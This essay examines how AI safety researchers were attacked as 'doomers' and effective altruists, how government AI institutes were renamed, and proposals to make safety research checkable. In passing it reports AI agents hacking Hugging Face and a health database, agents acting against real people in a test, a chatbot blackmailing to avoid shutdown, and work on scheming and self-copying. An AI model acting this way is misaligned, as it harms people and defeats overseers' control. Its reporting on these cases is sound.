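Much of what the critics say about money is accurate. Sacks relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports her finding that a few donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce the risk. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (through Open Philanthropy), the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. A journalist who hears the same warning from ten organisations with the same funder should not count it as ten independent opinions.

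The $1 billion also paid for technical research, so Sacks was misleading when he called all of it propaganda money. His claim that it turned Americans against AI is even weaker. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed the harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to measure the effect of a few donors. In polls, Americans also worry less about extinction than about hacking or lost jobs.

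The industry ties are real too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for restraint. Torres (2026) expected the sale to bring effective altruism billions of dollars in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. But Sacks and Trump made incompatible accusations against the company. Sacks thought Anthropic wanted regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals. Trump asked why AI firms would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If Trump was right, greed is a poor explanation of why Amodei asked for regulation.

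Competition with China is probably the critics' best argument against slowing down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination could provide that time without giving up America's lead. If the lead is shorter than the delay, America would keep it only if China also slowed down or fell further behind for some other reason. He proposes trying to coordinate globally but acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify. An official who expects China to cheat can therefore believe everything safety researchers report about current models and still reject a slowdown.

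The evidence for some of the forecasts is also thin. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. The attack happened, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated it, but the forecast also depends on how quickly models improve and how well people defend their systems. Maréchal (2026) complains in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* that people now treat speculative beliefs about AI's importance as settled fact. She applies this criticism to the industry's promises as well as its threats.

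Republicans are not the only people who attack effective altruism. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The New Republic, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. During the Pentagon dispute, the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 warned readers who disliked the administration not to glorify Anthropic, citing the company's alignment with effective altruists. Torres and the White House memo both place Amodei among the movement's founders, though they have almost nothing else in common. Because each party has its own reasons to dislike the label, it may not divide them as the theory of partisan identity predicts.

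### The replies

Anthropic's leaders mostly answered that the label did not fit them. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother has repeatedly denied being a member of the movement. These denials may be true, but they don't challenge the idea that a connection to the movement would discredit the company's research. They are also risky, because readers who later learn of the family and funding ties may feel misled, as readers of the Lancet statement did when they learned of Peter Daszak's ties.

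Open Philanthropy told Fortune that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and that much of its funding went to scientific progress. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that if wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it".

The philosopher Peter Singer defended effective altruism but rejected the other label for himself, writing, "I am not an AI doomer." He wrote that donors guided by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. He added that effective altruists had warned a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that the recent hacks had proved them right. A source's record is a better guide to its credibility than its group membership, but judging that record requires counting failed predictions too.

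Researchers replied with evidence and with the July statement, which 1,171 people signed. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. So many people at rival companies are hard to dismiss as one small movement, although they share an industry. In a comment published with the statement, the computer security researcher Dawn Song cited her group's tests, which show that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software, a claim other laboratories can check.

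### Labels for the other side

People who want stricter rules also use labels, and the most damaging may be the comparison with the tobacco industry. Nicolas Kayser-Bril applied it to companies that talk too much about extinction. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, applies it to companies that might hide or distort evidence of danger, as cigarette makers did for decades. She reports a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. She also mentions reports that Meta had submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark instead of the one it released.

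The comparison with tobacco companies is useful where it leads to facts like these, but it can also make people look guilty for requesting evidence. Hiscott quotes a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who said that a demand for scientific proof was "usually the first reaction of the guilty". Innocent people ask for proof too, and safety researchers should want them to. Hiscott accepts that the analogy has limits, since some AI leaders publicise the dangers of AI, which cigarette companies did not do for smoking.

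Each side also accuses the other of buying its support. Sacks has endorsed a political operation with more than $100 million to spend on the midterm elections, partly to punish candidates who favour tougher regulation. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that more than 80 influencers were probably paid to share pro-industry articles, including attacks on "AI doomers". The site belongs to The Midas Project, a group critical of AI companies, and much of the article's case is inference because most of the posts did not disclose any payment. If the article is right, counting hostile posts about doomers will overstate how many people independently came to dislike them.

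### The White House accord

On 29 September, two years to the day after Newsom's veto, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, and the others were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI company. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

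- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and try to prevent unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the rest.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

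Some of this closely resembles what Amodei had asked for 17 days before the signing.

| What Amodei proposed | What the accord contains |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with ongoing access like that of employees | An outside auditor or evaluator for each company, with no promise of such access |
| Common safety standards among companies in democracies | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices |
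| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Governments requiring other companies to accept outside evaluators | A voluntary commitment, with a mention of possible future laws |
| An attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments | Nothing |

A movement's name can therefore come under attack while the government adopts some of its proposals. In the accord, the companies promise to monitor "alignment", the researchers' own technical term. The administration gave some credence to the claim that models can behave dangerously, but denied the legitimacy of the people best known for making it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

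But the adopted proposals were the easiest to accept, and they were not unique to effective altruists. Banks and other large companies already have internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, and Amodei himself cited bank supervisors as a precedent for his evaluators. The administration rejected the distinctive and expensive proposal, which was to slow down. The label may have helped officials reject it by letting them dismiss a slowdown as ideology and present audits as common sense. It may also have made the accord easier to sign, because the president had just denounced the doomers and would have been hard to accuse of being one.

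The administration had also accepted testing but resisted delay in the spring. In May, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compared the arrangement to the system Democrats had set up under President Biden. Basu reported that officials considered a 90-day review before each release, but that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders objected to the delay.

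The accord did not end the attacks either. On 9 October, Kyrylenko (2026) reported in *Trump Declares AI Holdouts “THE ENEMY” As Washington Targets Tech Critics* that Trump was calling people who held out against AI the enemy. Kyrylenko, who writes for The New American, a magazine of the right-wing John Birch Society, objected that technological ambitions do not override constitutional rights.

### Effects on researchers

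Reports on the campaign describe what happened to a movement, a company and its chief executive, but contain very little about whether individual researchers lost grants, jobs or invitations to testify. Such losses are hard for outsiders to detect, because committees seldom explain why they did not invite someone.

In December 2023, leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties questioned a federal plan to fund AI safety research at RAND. They complained that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and had not benefited enough from outside criticism. This challenge to the field's credibility did not depend on any ideological label. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, because they feared that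 his ties to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity. The government appointed him the next month anyway.

Anthropic has suffered larger losses, but they have several possible causes. The Pentagon's order followed a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The controls concerned the models' capabilities, and the models returned on 1 July. The clearest sign of lost access is a more personal rejection from months before the memo. When Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because, one of them told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird".

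The label has also affected people chosen partly to avoid it. Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, got more than 60 of his loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, to ask him in May to review the most powerful models before release. Its organisers presumably hoped that conservative messengers would persuade conservatives, which the Spanish experiment with local politicians suggests they can. But effective altruists had helped to start the group, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some Trump allies wondered whether it was "astroturf", a campaign that poses as grassroots to hide its wealthy backers. This looks like stigma by association, although it is fair to ask whether a campaign has a hidden sponsor.

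Silence is harder to detect than any of these. A week before the accord, Basu reported that people inside AI laboratories feared warnings about catastrophic risk would come to sound like opposition to Trump. Some may stop giving such warnings as a result. To check, someone could ask the 1,171 people who signed the July statement to sign a similar one now, and separately ask them, anonymously, whether they still agree with it. If most still agreed but far fewer signed, fear of the label would be a plausible explanation, but so would pressure from employers or an approaching share sale.

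### What one case can show about cause

The case shows that attacking a movement's name is not always enough to stop outside audits of AI companies. It can't show how much the attacks achieved, because nobody knows what Trump would have signed without them. He might have accepted binding rules or signed nothing.

The order of events is also a poor guide to the campaign's effect. The companies signed the accord two weeks after the "hoax" posts, but also after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and an Australian health database, and after Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The clause about unintended hacking is more likely a response to those incidents than to comments about effective altruism. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and most voters wanted stricter rules. Any of these pressures could have produced an accord even if the campaign had made officials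 trust safety researchers less.

The choice of outside auditors may reveal more about the label's effect than the accord does. Amodei named METR, which has long experience of testing advanced models, as an example of a suitable evaluator. But METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded, so a critic could easily attach the label to it. If the companies pass over such groups for accounting firms that know much less about AI, and officials give the groups' ideology as the reason, the label will have kept researchers from helping to carry out a policy they had helped to propose.

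## Case reports: changing the name of the field

In 2025, the British and American governments took the word "safety" out of the names of the bodies that test AI models for them. Some funders and researchers also changed or disowned names. If a name had been holding the research back, a new one should have helped even with the same experiments.

### Britain's AI Safety Institute

A Conservative government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said in the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". The release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

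Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the institute's priorities as ones the team had "always focussed on". That is only partly true. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for early tests, one of which included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The table compares those areas with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) and with later posts on its blog.

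| Area in 2023 | After the renaming | Example of later work |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks, weapons and other misuse | Kept, with more on crime | Tests of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview |
| Effects on society, including manipulation and bias | Manipulation kept, bias dropped | Large experiments on how chatbots persuade people |
| Weaknesses in models' safeguards | Kept | A new automated attack on the best-defended systems |
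| Loss of human control | Kept | A set of tests of whether models can copy themselves |

Research grew in the last area, which the word "doomer" fits best. The AI Security Institute launched an alignment project with Amazon, Anthropic and its Canadian counterpart, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and had chosen 60 studies to fund. The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and later had more than 100 technical staff. Its blog lists 23 posts from the year before the renaming and about 70 from the 20 months after.

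The growth may be unrelated to the new name, since the institute had been hiring quickly from the start. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the word "security" was chosen to disguise a shutdown of safety research.

The institute dropped its focus on bias, which is a subject for AI ethics. *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, in The Independent, quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as "deeply concerned". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department dealt with bias. No title or summary on the institute's blog mentions bias, even before the renaming, so the government may have dropped work it had promised rather than work already under way, although a blog is not a full record of research. The AI Now Institute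 objected to the renamed institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, because AI models have security weaknesses of their own.

Kyle also told the committee that the new name matched "public expectations", but he gave no evidence. "AI safety" had scored six out of seven in Rethink Priorities' British pilot the year before, so voters probably weren't demanding a change. The new name may also have been meant for Washington. Fortune (2025) noted that Kyle's remarks closely resembled the Trump administration's line on AI, though similar language is weak evidence of a motive.

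### The American institute

In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent new instructions to the research partners of its US AI Safety Institute. Wired reported at the time that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre would still test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and help protect American companies from regulation abroad.

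In an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Lutnick's list of tasks supports both readings, as does some of the published work. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities, published in July 2026, used much the same type of test, but on a Chinese competitor's model.

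The centre's worst troubles came almost a year after it lost "safety" from its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. The joint assessment had appeared only weeks earlier, so the name change is a poor explanation for the halt in publishing, and the unsettled leadership is a better one. The centre also receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

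That autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials were to move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that politicians would alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it money. The centre has continued some of its public work, asking on 24 November for comments on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI adds to what a person could do without it, for example in making a weapon.

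A less controversial name might at least make it easier for politicians to support the work. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the centre into law under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). But the committee was also unanimous on most of the other AI bills it considered that day, so the vote is weak evidence that the name made a difference.

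### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", without changing its legal definition. By the next day, NIST's AI page, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. The National Science Foundation's *Super Intelligence* page now describes the agency as a major funder of "SI research". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) uses internal documents and recordings to show NASA's leaders hurrying to change the agency's communications and digital systems. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

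The order could make safety researchers harder to understand, even though it did not immediately change anyone's experiments. Since Bostrom's book, they have used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. If a federal office says it sorts its mail with "Super Intelligence", a reader may struggle to see why anyone would want to ban superintelligence. The change will also make relevant government records harder to find for anyone who later searches for "AI safety", just as the renaming of sociobiology makes searches harder for historians.

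### Researchers' own names

Researchers began renaming the field before governments did. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British institute, traces these changes and argues that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to gain legitimacy, because the term also covered ordinary problems such as self-driving car crashes.

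This worked well enough that "AI safety" no longer identified them. Yarin Gal, the institute's other research director, used the term for his own work but did not use "AI existential safety", which others had promoted to recover the narrower meaning. "Alignment" became popular for the same reason. Yudkowsky and others also took up "AI notkilleveryoneism", which companies are unlikely to borrow because it is so clumsy.

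More recently, a researcher told the essay's author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. By then, "AI safety" again suggested extinction, and the Trump administration had also associated it with "wokeness", which encouraged the move to "AI security".

These accounts suggest that a new name helps only until outsiders learn who uses it. A broad name attracts people who don't share the founders' fears, so the founders then need a narrower one, which soon carries the old reputation. The essay is one insider's recollection, though, and its author concludes that confusion over "AI safety" has not done much harm. Other countries have also kept the name. Australia still has an AI Safety Institute, even though the network of such bodies now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,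 Evaluation and Science.

### Disowning effective altruism

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said the change reflected its growth from mainly advising Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, to working with many donors. David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" the same month. The timing was probably a coincidence, since organisations usually plan a new name long in advance, but a suspicious reader could still see the name as a response to the attack. The new name has done little to obscure the organisation's ties to Moskovitz. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* identified Coefficient Giving as Moskovitz's philanthropy and named him among Anthropic's early investors.

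Anthropic's leaders instead denied being effective altruists, with little success. In September 2026, Torres still called Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Critics like Torres focus on ties through money, staff and friendships, which remain even if someone stops using the name or never used it.

Some people who distance themselves from effective altruism do so sincerely. Torres recalls a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk saying in 2019 that effective altruism was "the devil", years before FTX collapsed or Trump's officials took an interest. Some of the movement's sharpest recent critics also worry about AI. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who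 left OpenAI over safety, told the Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

The website that published Williams also carries an essay by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with very happy AIs. Utilitarians think the best action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, so if AIs could be much happier than humans, some utilitarians might not mind AIs replacing people. Hendrycks also has an industry tie, since he advises xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

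Critics such as Williams and Kokotajlo think effective altruists are too attached to AI companies to stop them, whereas the Trump administration attacks effective altruists for trying to slow the companies down. A researcher who drops the name might satisfy the administration but would still have to answer these critics.

The ties also affect credibility. In the foot-powder experiment, a conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as a flaw in the research did. A donor who funds safety research and has invested in Anthropic might benefit from a study that embarrasses Anthropic's rivals. Readers would reasonably want to know about the investment, whatever the foundation is called.

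Spending and hiring can also undo the benefit of a new name. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that the movement increasingly funds its own members. It also reports that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud in the FTX case.

### "Doomer" and the new messengers

People called doomers can refuse the word, as Peter Singer did, or accept it, as the blogger Fernando Borretti did. The main argument for accepting it is that an insult loses its force once its targets use it cheerfully. "Quaker" began as mockery, and rationalists don't seem to mind being called "rats". The main argument for refusing is that the word turns an estimate, which new evidence could change, into an identity that people feel they have to defend. Unlike "Quaker", which described people who did sometimes tremble,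 "doomer" is also inaccurate, because few people who work on AI safety think their efforts are futile.

Politics has made the label "doomer" riskier to accept. According to the Inquirer, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies use it for the whole AI safety community. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Others may now connect the label with violence, even when a person adopts it as a joke.

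Some groups have tried changing who delivers the message. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks and required 60% of their posts during the program to be about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own channel's videos in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million on one paid collaboration with a YouTuber.

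This strategy reaches more people, but views don't measure belief, and paid messengers can be accused of astroturfing, as Humans First was. Popular videos can also distort the research. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI, made a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he found deep in the paper. The video then got 10 million views. A viewer who looks up the paper and finds that it is mostly about blackmail may trust the next warning less.

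Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, simply leaves out the label. He introduces himself to strangers in bars as an AI researcher, then tells them he thinks everyone might die. He says people usually want to hear more, though that doesn't show how many of them believe him.

### Making the work easier to check

Researchers could also keep their name and give readers less reason to rely on it. In July, Navaie (2026), at Lancaster University, proposed a code for doing this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter standards than ordinary AI research for two reasons. Safety researchers often have to show that a system won't do something, while most AI researchers try to show that it can. Safety researchers also need to know about the worst cases, while most AI researchers report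 average performance. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of conversations would still misbehave 1,000 times in a million conversations.

The code has eight principles. Journals, funders or laboratories would score research against them on a three-level scale. A good score would mean that outsiders can check a claim, not that the AI system is safe. One principle calls for independent verification. Another asks researchers to keep a structured list of what they are unsure about and to quantify the remaining risk. Because some results could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, the code has four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding what is too dangerous to publish. It also includes seven safeguards against gaming the scores.

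To see how far the field falls short, Navaie examined ten alignment papers.

| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it |
|---|---|
| A discussion of remaining risks or uncertainty | 9 of 10 |
| Results for worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 of 10 |
| Adequate transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 |

None of the ten papers had independent verification, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all alignment papers had independent verification, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 6% of the time. Navaie also scored the papers alone. A larger study with a second scorer is under way.

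A bigger problem is that the measure counted a paper as verified only if it cited a replication, outside audit or outside attack test of its own main claim. A new paper usually can't cite a replication because nobody has done one yet. The insecure-code study would probably have scored zero when it first appeared, although OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect within months. Many papers in other sciences would fail for the same reason, and the pilot had no comparison group. Tracking each claim for two years after publication would be a fairer test.

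Navaie's argument also deals more with claims that a system is safe than with claims that it is dangerous. He wants researchers to treat every safety claim as though it were false, but people who distrust "doomers" mostly doubt claims of danger. Independent verification would help with both kinds of claim. *Lessons from a Chimp* asked for better controls in studies of scheming, so a code meant to win over sceptics should be as strict about alarming results as about reassuring ones.

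A laboratory that adopts the code alone may look worse than a rival that hides its failures. Navaie treats this as a coordination problem for funders and journals to solve. In a separate audit of eight papers, scorers agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), which suggests the scoring is practical. Nobody has tested whether readers are more likely to believe a paper that scores well.

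The British institute already follows some of the code. It has published its testing software since 2024, so others can rerun many of its evaluations. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during one of its own tests, then published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved that way. Critics could fairly worry about the institute's independence, because the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the day it renamed the institute. But a report that embarrasses both the institute and Anthropic is better evidence of independence than the word "safety" or "security" in the institute's name.

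Checking will not settle every dispute. Navaie accepts, much as Gebru and Torres argue, that no finite set of tests can prove a general-purpose system safe, and nobody can replicate a forecast of extinction. Checking also does little for researchers' legitimacy. Renaming may be the better choice for a government office whose funding depends on politicians who dislike a word, as long as the office keeps publishing. Disowning a movement makes sense for researchers with no ties to it, but those with ties would be safer disclosing them.

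For readers like Josh Marshall, though, checking has an advantage over the other strategies. He distrusted the RAND report because of the people named in its footnotes, and RAND would have cited the same people if it had called the subject "AI security". Citations to replications by laboratories outside that network would have given him another basis for judging the report.
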